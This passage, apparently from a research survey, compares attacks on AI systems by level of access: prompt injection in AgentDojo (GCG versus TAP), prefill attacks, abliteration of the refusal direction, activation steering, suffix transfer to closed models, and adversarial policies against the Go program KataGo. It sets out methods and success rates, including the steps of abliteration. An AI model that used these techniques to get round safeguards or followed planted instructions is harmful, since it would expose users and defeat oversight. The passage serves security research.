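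Yuan and colleagues measured how far outputs can drift by running four open models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, varied most. In BF16, a 16-bit number format, its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answer to a given problem varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both figures fell to zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, had a standard deviation of only 1.92 points in BF16.

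The outputs start to differ where two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but on another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. From then on, the two replies continue from different text and can end up very different.

Rounding therefore matters mostly for attacks that barely work. If a suffix makes the wanted opening 99% likely, a shift of a few percentage points makes little difference. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection, estimates that rerunning the same 52 attacks on gpt-oss-20b at temperature zero changes the number of successes by one or two. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* compared thousands of replies from OpenAI's API with the random seed fixed and found that the differences were sparse and fell at a small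 number of token positions.

### One try and many tries

Most products don't run at temperature zero, so an attack has a probability of success rather than a fixed outcome. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) sampled ten replies to every attack and had a judge model score them. They call the average score the jailbreak's strength and the best score its success. The two can differ a great deal.

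Suppose an attack works on 70% of sampled replies, and each try is independent.

| Tries | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 49% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 2.8% |

The middle column (1 − 0.3ⁿ) applies to someone who wants one harmful answer and can keep asking. The right-hand column (0.7ⁿ) applies to an attack that has to work at every one of several steps. Someone who plants an instruction in a single email may get only one try. An attacker with a local copy can estimate their chances beforehand. A hundred private samples would estimate the 70% success rate to within about five percentage points (one standard error).

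Repetition only helps with things that change between tries. Sampling does, but a product keeps the same system prompt from one try to the next. Suppose an attack always works under 70% of the system prompts that the attacker considers plausible and never works under the others. The average over those prompts is again 70%, but ten tries against one product still succeed only 70% of the time. In general, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

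P(n) = Σ_c w_c [1 − (1 − p_c)ⁿ]

where c runs over the possible configurations of the product, w_c is the probability that the attacker gives to each, and p_c is the attack's success rate per try in that configuration. More tries bring the bracket close to 1 wherever p_c is above zero and leave it at 0 everywhere else. An attacker with many targets has less to worry about, because an attack that fails on three products in ten still works on seven.

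### The text around the attack

The hidden system prompt is probably the largest of these fixed unknowns. The large swings Park and colleagues produced by changing only the system prompt are extreme but not isolated. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack they tested, at least one of five persona prompts made the attack work better than it did by default. They also tried 15 everyday role prompts from a public collection, using an attack that worked on 14% of requests by default. A philosophy tutor prompt raised this rate by 50 percentage points, and a performance engineer prompt lowered it by 10.

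An attacker who guesses only the gist of the deployed system's prompt would learn roughly which kinds of persona help an attack most, but not the actual success rate, or even reliably whether it is above the default. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each of five persona prompts ten times and reran one attack on Llama-2-13B. The personas ranked in the same order by how much they helped the attack, but for each persona, the average success rate for the rewordings was 6 to 17 percentage points above the rate for the original. The original wording of an agreeable persona lowered the rate from the default 14% to 6%, while its rewordings averaged 18%.

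The model's internal state, which only someone with the weights can read, also helps predict whether an attack will succeed. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state from just before the model begins its reply. Given one attack that succeeded and one that failed, the classifier ranked them correctly about 97% of the time, and 89% of the time on everyday role prompts it hadn't seen in training.

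Russinovich's replay test shows the effect of a prompt written for security. The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a 2025 competition in which people wrote emails to hijack an AI assistant. The 461,640 submissions included 2,018 different texts that had fully succeeded. Russinovich replayed these texts on gpt-oss-20b, which wasn't one of the competition's models. There were 2,052 test episodes, one for each level that each text had beaten. Without the paper's proposed defence, the attack succeeded in 128 episodes (6%).

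The competition's scenario hardened the prompt in two ways. The system prompt included a block warning about injected instructions, and the user's message included a line telling the model not to follow instructions in the emails. In a sample of 256 episodes, removing both protections raised the attack success rate from 7.0% to 25.4%, while keeping either one held it close to 7.0%. The rise was about nine times as large as the variation that Russinovich attributes to batching. An attacker who had tested these texts on a copy of the model without either protection would have overestimated their success rate against the hardened assistant by a factor of more than three.

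The rates are low partly because the contestants wrote their emails for other models. But the model and the emails were the same with and without the hardening, so the gap between 7.0% and 25.4% comes from the surrounding text. In 73% of a larger set of failed replays, the model quoted the attacker's request while declining it.

### KataGo, a nearly exact simulation

An attacker has much less to guess when the target is a game-playing program. A Go program's input is the position, the recent moves and the rules, all of which both players can see, and it has no hidden system prompt. KataGo, an open-source program released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

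Given a position, KataGo's neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program searches ahead by exploring possible continuations and running the network on them. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions explored for each move. Even without search, the network that Wang and colleagues attacked played about as well as a top-100 European player. They estimated that at 4,096 visits it was much stronger than any human.

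The researchers who attacked KataGo limited themselves to grey-box access. They could run its network on any position, but they didn't read its weights or compute gradients through it. Anyone who installs the program has at least this much access.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second program, the adversary, by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. A normal Go program plans ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The faster version of this planning took each predicted move straight from the network, without KataGo's search. The exact version ran KataGo's full search for each predicted move, which multiplied the computation by the number of visits in that search. Because the adversary started from random play and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, they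 trained it against older, weaker versions first and later gradually increased KataGo's search.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, then passing too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training that used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's own. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the same adversary won 88% of games when it simulated the search exactly and 15% when it used the approximation that took less computing.

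Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by preventing KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. The training took 2,223 days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip, about 14% of what KataGo's had taken. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

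This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Approximating KataGo's search takes less compute than simulating it exactly, and it worked so well that exact simulation gave no improvement in tests with up to 128 visits. An approximate copy seems to be enough to exploit a broad weakness, while a narrow trick like the passing one depends on predicting the opponent closely.

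The adversary isn't a strong Go player, and human amateurs can beat it. It wins only because KataGo misjudges one kind of position.

### From the copy to other programs and to people

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It still planned its moves using KataGo as the model of its opponent, so it kept predicting the wrong replies.

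The adversary's exact moves were mostly useless against other Go programs, but people made the underlying idea work against many of them. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else ran, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Pelrine didn't need the bot's settings or access to its network, having already learned from the simulation what to look for. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a closed program from Tencent.

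### Defences and new adversaries

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's creator, began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 test games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the new networks for about 1,155 more V100 GPU-days. The retrained adversary used a slightly different form of the cyclic attack and won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000.

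In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was Wu's continued training on cyclic positions. In the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They chose this architecture because Wu had suggested that KataGo's convolutional network judged large groups badly because it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. They then trained fresh adversaries against each defended program. The 27% in the table comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

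| Defended program | New attack | Visits by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
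| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from capturing one back. The other attacks were all variants of the ring attack, and Tseng and colleagues thought a human would find them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had learned to handle the variants it trained on, but not how to defend against the ring attack in general.

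The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won most of its games at 512 visits and almost none at 4,096, and further training didn't help. But training an adversary still took much less computing than training its target: 6% as much for the gift adversary and less than 5% for the separately trained one.

Stopping one particular attack was easier. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all eight of the earlier adversaries it had trained against. In that experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. But KataGo's developers publish each new network, so an attacker can run the search again on the improved version. Both teams trained against a frozen copy, which is a fair model of a program that doesn't change once released. Tseng and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, updating the program while an adversary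 is still learning to beat it, so that a frozen copy would soon be out of date.

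## How much does access to weights raise attack success?

The researchers who beat KataGo ran its network without reading its weights. To measure what the weights themselves add, researchers have to attack the same model with different levels of access. Gradients have so far added little for attackers who can change only the text a language model reads. Attackers who also control how the model runs can often get a model that refused nearly every harmful request to answer nearly all of them.

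### Prompt injection with and without gradients

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared a white-box and a black-box prompt injection attack on the same small open model, Qwen3-4B. In both, the attacker could plant text in an email, a document or a web page, but could not change the system prompt, the user's message or the model.

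The tests took place in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where a model works as an assistant with tools for office work, banking, travel booking and the chat service Slack. In one test, a user asks who else is invited to an event, and the assistant reads the calendar entry. The attacker has planted an instruction in that entry, and the attack succeeds if the assistant sends an email the user never asked for. AgentDojo checks whether the email went out, so no person or model has to judge the result. Hofer and colleagues picked five user tasks and four attacker goals in each of the four areas and paired every task with every goal in the same area, for a total of 80 pairs.

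The white-box attack, GCG, placed 15 tokens before and 15 after a plain statement of the attacker's goal, then improved them over 800 steps with 256 candidates each, or 204,800 in total. The search aimed for a reply in which the assistant agrees in ordinary words to do what the attacker wants, because aiming for the exact tool command worked less well. Hofer and colleagues also rejected any candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back, so the finished injections, unlike some of the strings in *Claudini*, would keep the same tokens when pasted into an email.

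The black-box attack was Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes several versions of an injection, the target responds to each, and another model scores the responses. TAP keeps the highest-scoring versions, has the first model improve them, and repeats.

GPT-5 wrote the injections and the smaller GPT-5-mini scored them. With these settings, one TAP search could produce at most 120 versions, compared with GCG's 204,800 candidates. Hofer and colleagues ran every search four times and tried each injection six times. The success rates below are the percentage of those attempts that succeeded.

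| Attack on Qwen3-4B | Access to the target | Separate injection for each task pair | One universal injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | White-box | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP, GPT-5 as writer | Black-box | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| TAP, GPT-5-mini as writer | Black-box | 36.6% | 10.7% |

TAP was also faster. A search for one task pair took about 0.6 hours, against 1.5 hours for GCG on an Nvidia H200 chip. A universal search took 2.4 hours, against 21.9 for GCG. TAP's times leave out the computing that OpenAI's servers did for the writer and the scorer.

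Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's instability at reasonable computing budgets. The loss changes erratically from one token swap to the next, so a search that always takes the best available swap can easily get stuck. TAP changes whole sentences at a time. If posing as an administrator fails, it can try a different story, which GCG would rarely reach by swapping single tokens.

TAP's lead varied by task. On Slack tasks, separate TAP injections succeeded about 67% of the time, but a plain instruction with no optimisation already worked about 25% of the time. On office tasks, where plain instructions almost never worked, universal GCG matched or beat TAP. Hofer and colleagues built the universal injections on 18 task pairs, none of them from travel. On Qwen3-4B, universal TAP did nearly as well on travel as on the tasks it was built on, while universal GCG's success rate fell further.

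They also ran TAP on GPT-5 itself, where it succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts with universal injections and 4.5% with separate ones. Switching the target from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5 cut TAP's success rate almost tenfold, while the two attacks' success rates on Qwen3-4B differed by less than a factor of two. Still, universal injections from at least one of the four searches worked on GPT-5 for 30% of the task pairs.

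### Poor information or poor search?

Having the weights can't make an attacker worse off in principle, because a weight holder can still use every black-box attack. An attacker who has Qwen3-4B's weights and knows about both methods could ignore the gradients and run TAP on a private copy, so they could get at least 45.2% on this test. The comparison between 24.1% and 45.2% is therefore between two search algorithms, and the weaker one needs gradients.

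The comparison also partly reflects the different models the two attacks used. TAP could draw on GPT-5's knowledge of persuasion and of how assistants work, while GCG had only the 4-billion-weight target. When GPT-5-mini wrote the universal injections instead, TAP's success rate fell to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's.

A closed-weight writer can also refuse to help. In early tests with GPT-5-mini, about 47% of search outcomes were refusals or empty injections, and changes to the set-up reduced this to about 23%. Some injections included an explicit warning to the target not to trust them. An attacker could avoid refusals by using an open-weight writer modified not to refuse, although it might be less capable than GPT-5.

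Hofer and colleagues tested how much the gradient helped by having GCG propose random token swaps on the Slack and office tasks, with everything else unchanged. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%, so the gradient seems to have added nothing, at least for prompt injection on the small model they tested. Geisler and colleagues had found the opposite for jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B.

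The weights still matter, because even the random version compared its candidates using the model's exact probabilities, which many hosted services don't return. The search methods also seem to fail to use much of what the weights provide. On the office tasks, GCG succeeded about 14% of the time with its 30 tokens split between both sides of the attacker's goal, 8% with all of them in front and 3% with all of them behind, even though the attacker had the same information about the model each time. The algorithms that AI agents wrote for *Claudini* likewise beat the best earlier white-box method on another prompt-injection test, with no extra information about the target.

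The success rates of both the white-box attack and TAP are best read as lower bounds. Better algorithms would probably help white-box attackers, but nobody knows by how much. TAP could also improve. Only 52% of the attacks on Qwen3-4B that its scorer rated as successful had actually worked, so its search often built on the wrong versions.

### Writing the start of the answer

A person who wants harmful output from an open model isn't limited to what prompt injection allows. They can prefill the response with the agreeable opening that GCG tries to make likely, such as "Sure, here is a limerick about cats".

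The probability of a reply that begins this way is a product of two factors:

p(opening and rest | request) = p(opening | request) × p(rest | request, opening)

Safety training often works mainly by shrinking the first factor, the chance that the model begins to agree. Suppose that chance is one in a million, and that once the model has begun to agree, it finishes the limerick 60% of the time. Prefilling removes the first factor, which raises the success rate from 0.6 in a million to 60%.

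Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested prefill attacks on 50 open models from six developers. They used 179 clearly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 115 openings for the model's reply, five in each of 23 styles. A copy of Google's Gemma 3 27B with its refusals removed wrote most of these openings. Two safeguard models rated the replies, and an attack counted as a success only if both rated the reply as strongly helpful for the harmful task. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times with no prefill.

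In a closer look at six large models, the best single style succeeded 74% of the time on GLM-4.7 and over 90% of the time on four others, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. When a request counted as answered if any of its 115 openings worked, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly all the models and 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models in a family were generally no safer than smaller ones.

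Some of this success came from repeated attempts. When Struppek and colleagues made each request to DeepSeek-R1 115 times without a prefill, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so prefilling could raise that share by at most 17 percentage points. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more consistently without a prefill.

Attack success depended heavily on the wording of the opening. Averaged over the six models, a generic agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, an agreement that named the task on 47.1%, and the most effective style on 73.7%. A model can begin by agreeing and then fail to comply, as Gemma 1.1 did in the GCG run that Geisler and colleagues describe, but elaborate openings make this less likely.

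When a model reasons before answering, an attacker can write the start of either its reasoning or its final answer. gpt-oss-120b gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests when the prefill opened its reasoning, but to at least 99% under a different arrangement. Under that arrangement, almost every style of prefill also reduced the model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems, from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points. A prefill designed for gpt-oss reduced accuracy by only 4.8 points and still drew harmful answers to 92.2% of the requests. The loss of accuracy matters less for requests that depend on recalling facts than for those that need careful reasoning.

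Several of the other reasoning models wrote detailed harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these responses as successes. This is fair when the attacker runs a local copy, because they can read all the text the model produces.

The gap remains in newer models. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With one short prefill, the same for every request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. The prefill needed no search or rewording, so anyone who finds such a text can pass it on to people with no skill. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro raises the same concern about fixed strings.

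Prefilling depends more on controlling the model than on knowing its internals, since the attacker never looks at a weight or a gradient. Struppek and colleagues note that several providers offer prefilling through their APIs, so publishing the weights isn't the only way to allow it. But a provider can remove the option from its own service, while a developer can't stop people from prefilling a model whose weights are public.

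### Removing refusals from the weights

Fine-tuning is the older way to stop a model from refusing. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that earlier research found training on a few harmful examples can weaken a model's refusals. They add that such training mostly removes the refusals that kept the model from sharing what it already knew, and often teaches it nothing new.

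A newer method, called abliteration, edits the weights without any further training. It relies on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that refusal in many models depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal state. At each layer, this state is a list of thousands of numbers, or in geometric terms a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The attacker runs the model on some requests that it refuses and some that it answers, averages the internal states for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction r. Removing it from an internal state h gives

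h′ = h − (r·h) r

If the state had only two numbers, h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0) would give h′ = (0, 4). The subtraction removes the part that pointed towards refusal and leaves the rest unchanged. The attacker can make it permanent by editing the weights, and the edited model then runs like any other.

Kuo and colleagues tried abliteration on models with two defences against harmful fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. SEAM links harmful and ordinary skills so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general abilities. The table shows how often versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to BeaverTails, a public set of test prompts, as judged by a fine-tuned Llama 2 model.

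| Version of the model | No attack | One generic prefill | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| With TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

SEAM does little against abliteration, which involves no harmful fine-tuning and so never triggers the damage. TAR held up much better here, though how well it does in general is unclear. On HarmBench, another public set, the paper gives two different success rates for abliteration against TAR, 33% and 77%, compared with 97% against the version with ordinary safety training.

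The weak results for prefilling are consistent with the larger study by Struppek and colleagues, in which generic openings were among the least effective styles. Kuo and colleagues used one generic opening for every request.

Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilling with abliteration. They took versions of three models from which other people had already removed the refusals, and ran each harmful request five times with no prefill. The success rates were 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for gpt-oss-120b, roughly what prefilling achieved when the attacker could try all 115 openings. GPT-5.2 then compared pairs of successful answers for clarity, completeness and depth. For gpt-oss-120b, it rated the prefilled answer better 87% of the time. For the Qwen models, it rated the abliterated version's answer better, 86% of the time for Instruct and 92%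 for Thinking.

### Changing the internal state while the model runs

An attacker can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights. *Activation Surgery* (Jenny, Dentan and colleagues, 2026) does this by pairing a refused request with a harmless one that differs by as few words as possible. If a model refuses to write a limerick about cats, the harmless request might ask for a letter about cats.

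The attacker runs the twin and records the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. The attacker then runs the refused request and, at each layer, moves the numbers that differ most from the twin's towards the twin's values. Each layer must run with its altered numbers before the attacker changes the next, because a change in one layer affects all the layers above it. The model writes the letter if the attacker copies too much, and still refuses if they copy too little. With an amount in between, the model can lose the signal to refuse but keep the request for a limerick.

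Jenny and colleagues tested this on Llama 4 Scout with the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG. The attack raised the share of requests to which the model gave usable harmful answers from 7.1% to 32.8%. Each attempt covered 32 combinations of settings and took just under ten minutes on average.

The rise is small compared with those from abliteration and good prefills, but the standard of success was stricter. GPT-4.1 first sorted the answers, and because it often rated vague ones as useful, people then inspected the three most promising answers to each request. The rate also depended on how many twins Jenny and colleagues tried. They had written only one for each request. When they tried up to three for the requests about cyberattacks and getting around security measures, success in that category rose from 39.8% to 69.1%.

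Attackers can intervene even earlier, at the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model converts its input tokens into. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, as pixels can, so an attacker can follow the gradient directly instead of guessing at token swaps. The resulting embeddings usually match no real text, so the attack works only where the attacker can feed numbers into the model. A hosted service that accepts only text doesn't allow this.

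### GLM-5.3 at three levels of control

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a large, recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, against attacks that need different amounts of control over the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the results by method, with 50 attempts at each variant.

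| Method | What the attacker must control | Attempts in which GLM-5.3 complied |
|---|---|---|
| False cover story | Only the text sent to the model | 64% |
| Prefilling | The start of the model's reasoning | 92% |
| Abliteration | The weights | 100% |

Attackers with more control over the model succeeded more often, although a false story alone worked most of the time. A score of 100% on 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 94%, so the difference between prefilling and abliteration may be small.

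Fasano and colleagues add that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk points out that an outsider could have tried only one of the three attacks on Claude, the cover story, because Anthropic's API doesn't allow prefilling and Claude's weights aren't public. Vonk also notes that Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models and competes with Zhipu.

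Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. The model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before the edit and between 2% and 12% afterwards, and its score on science questions did not fall. The edit applies to all later requests, and one person can make it and share the edited model with everyone else. According to Vonk, modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. People can download one without paying to remove the refusals themselves, but they still need data-centre hardware to run a model of this size.

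Someone who wants harmful output from an open model itself rarely needs an adversarial suffix. Suffixes can work very well, but finding one can take thousands of trials. A prefill takes none, and an edited copy of the model may be available to download. For some tasks, the attacker may not need any of these methods. An evaluation of Kimi K3 by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, published by NIST, found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyber exploits.

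An attacker who can only send text to a system that someone else runs can't use any of these shortcuts. For example, a person who plants an instruction in an email can't write the opening of the assistant's reply or edit its weights. For that attacker, the rise from 0.3% to 99.4% on Kimi K3.1 Pro is irrelevant, and the results of Hofer and colleagues are a much better guide.

### Why rates from different papers don't line up

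It would be a mistake to rank these attacks by their published success rates, since each group measured something different.

| Work | Who decided whether an attack succeeded | What the main figures count |
|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues | A program that checked what the assistant had done | The share of single attempts, over 80 task pairs |
| Struppek and colleagues | Two safeguard models, which had to agree | Requests answered with any of 5 openings, or any of 115 |
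| Kuo and colleagues | One model, answering yes or no | Prompts for which any of 96 versions of the edit worked |
| Jenny and colleagues | GPT-4.1, then people | Requests answered under any of 32 settings |

Studies differ in what they count as a successful attack. Jenny and colleagues complain that many papers count any reply that isn't a refusal, even if it would be no use to anyone. Struppek and colleagues used a stricter standard, but they relied on automatic judges and didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so a wrong recipe could count as a success.

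Success rates also depend on which requests are tested. With no attack, the TAR version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 4% of AdvBench requests and 29% of HarmBench requests. Most requests in both sets are for information. Prompt injection is harder because the model must take a particular action with the right details, such as the correct account number. This may be one reason the rates Hofer and colleagues found are lower than those for jailbreaks.

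The number of tries probably distorts comparisons most. Kuo and colleagues report that on the SEAM model, a randomly chosen version of the abliteration edit succeeded on 4% of BeaverTails prompts. A version chosen for its results on other prompts succeeded on 58%, and counting a success by any of the 96 versions gave 73%. If the 96 tries had been independent, a 4% success rate would have become 98%. The real figure is lower because no version worked on some prompts. The generic prefill succeeded 6% of the time on the same model and prompts, so abliteration succeeds slightly less often than the prefill if each attack gets one random try, but about twelve times as often if the attacker can try all 96 versions.

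## Do attacks found on open models work on closed ones?

An attacker who can only send text or images to a closed model can still develop attacks on an open one first. Published success rates for these attacks on closed models range from 0% to 99%. The rates vary mostly with the type of attack and the choice of models, and partly with how many tries each study allows.

### Suffixes against the models of 2023

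Zou and colleagues made transfer famous. They ran GCG on 25 harmful requests and kept three suffixes. Two came from searches on two sizes of Vicuna together, and the third came from a search that also included two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They also joined the three into one long suffix. Then they attached the suffixes to 388 other harmful requests and sent these to commercial models.

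| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| The long suffix | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
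| Any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts a request as broken if any of the four suffixes worked. For PaLM 2, Google's model at the time, the researchers also sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful, so its 66.0% success rate allows up to 32 tries per request. GPT-4 answered 8% of the requests without any attack, so the suffixes account for about 39 percentage points of its 46.9%.

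Searching longer on the open models didn't always make attacks work better on the closed ones. In the search that used four models, transfer to the closed ones rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then fell. Meanwhile, the loss on the open models levelled off, so an attacker watching only the local copies wouldn't have noticed the drop in transfer.

A little manual work on the target model made up much of the difference. One of the researchers spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 still refused, and the model then complied with nearly all of them.

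All of these models are long out of date, but the experiment showed that a search on models with 7 to 13 billion weights could produce text that worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers had never seen.

### The same test on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the experiment in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They again found transfer to GPT-3.5 but little to GPT-4. They put little weight on either result, because OpenAI could have patched its models against the published method and outsiders can't see its system prompts or filters. A failure on GPT-4 might mean that the suffixes don't transfer, or only that OpenAI had blocked them.

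They therefore did most of their work on 13 open models, which nobody could have changed in between. They used the same groups of source models as in 2023 and searched for three suffixes on each. They judged the replies with Llama-Guard, a safeguard model from Meta, instead of a cruder check for typical refusal phrases. They also subtracted the share of requests that each model answered harmfully without a suffix.

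Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain was zero, even though the test used the same requests as the search that built the suffixes. These three models had received a more thorough kind of safety training than most of the others.

Meade and colleagues then generated suffixes using six such models individually and three pairs of them. None of the nine setups produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa.

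Part of this is a failure to break the source models themselves. Suffixes built on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the rate of harmful answers from that same model by an average of only 4 percentage points. Of three suffixes built on both Llama 2 models together, two drew no harmful answers from either. These suffixes had little effect to transfer, so the study is at least as much about the limits of GCG on well-trained models as about whether different models share weaknesses. The study acknowledges that transferable suffixes may exist and limits its claim to how reliably GCG finds them.

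### Gradient search against newer closed models

The transfer test by Hofer and colleagues avoids that problem. They chose 20 of their AgentDojo task pairs for which GCG had found injections that worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B, and tried those injections unchanged on seven other models.

| Model | Separate injection for each task pair | Universal injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
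| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

The universal injections kept about three quarters of their success on Qwen3-32B, which is eight times the size of the source model, but less than a twentieth on GPT-5. Two differences in the setup may explain why the transfer within the Qwen family seems to contradict the Llama 2 result. Every injection here had already worked on its source, and the goal was to redirect an assistant rather than overcome a refusal.

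Searching privately on an open model worked less well against GPT-5 than attacking it directly with TAP. TAP's 4.7% success rate on GPT-5 was higher than that of the transferred suffixes, even though the transfer test used task pairs picked in the suffixes' favour. However, TAP sends every attempt to OpenAI.

All these injections came from one small model, and Hofer and colleagues expect a search over several models at once might transfer better. They also cite two newer methods, RAILS and AutoInject, whose developers report that their attacks transfer to closed or frontier models. RAILS uses local search and AutoInject trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, so neither relies on gradients the way GCG does.

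*SALSA*, from November 2026, reports much higher success rates. Its generator was trained on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found on small versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In a test on 100 harmful requests, its attacks succeeded on 99% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% against GPT-4o, as judged by gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Both targets were several generations old by then, since OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-3.5 Turbo before that.

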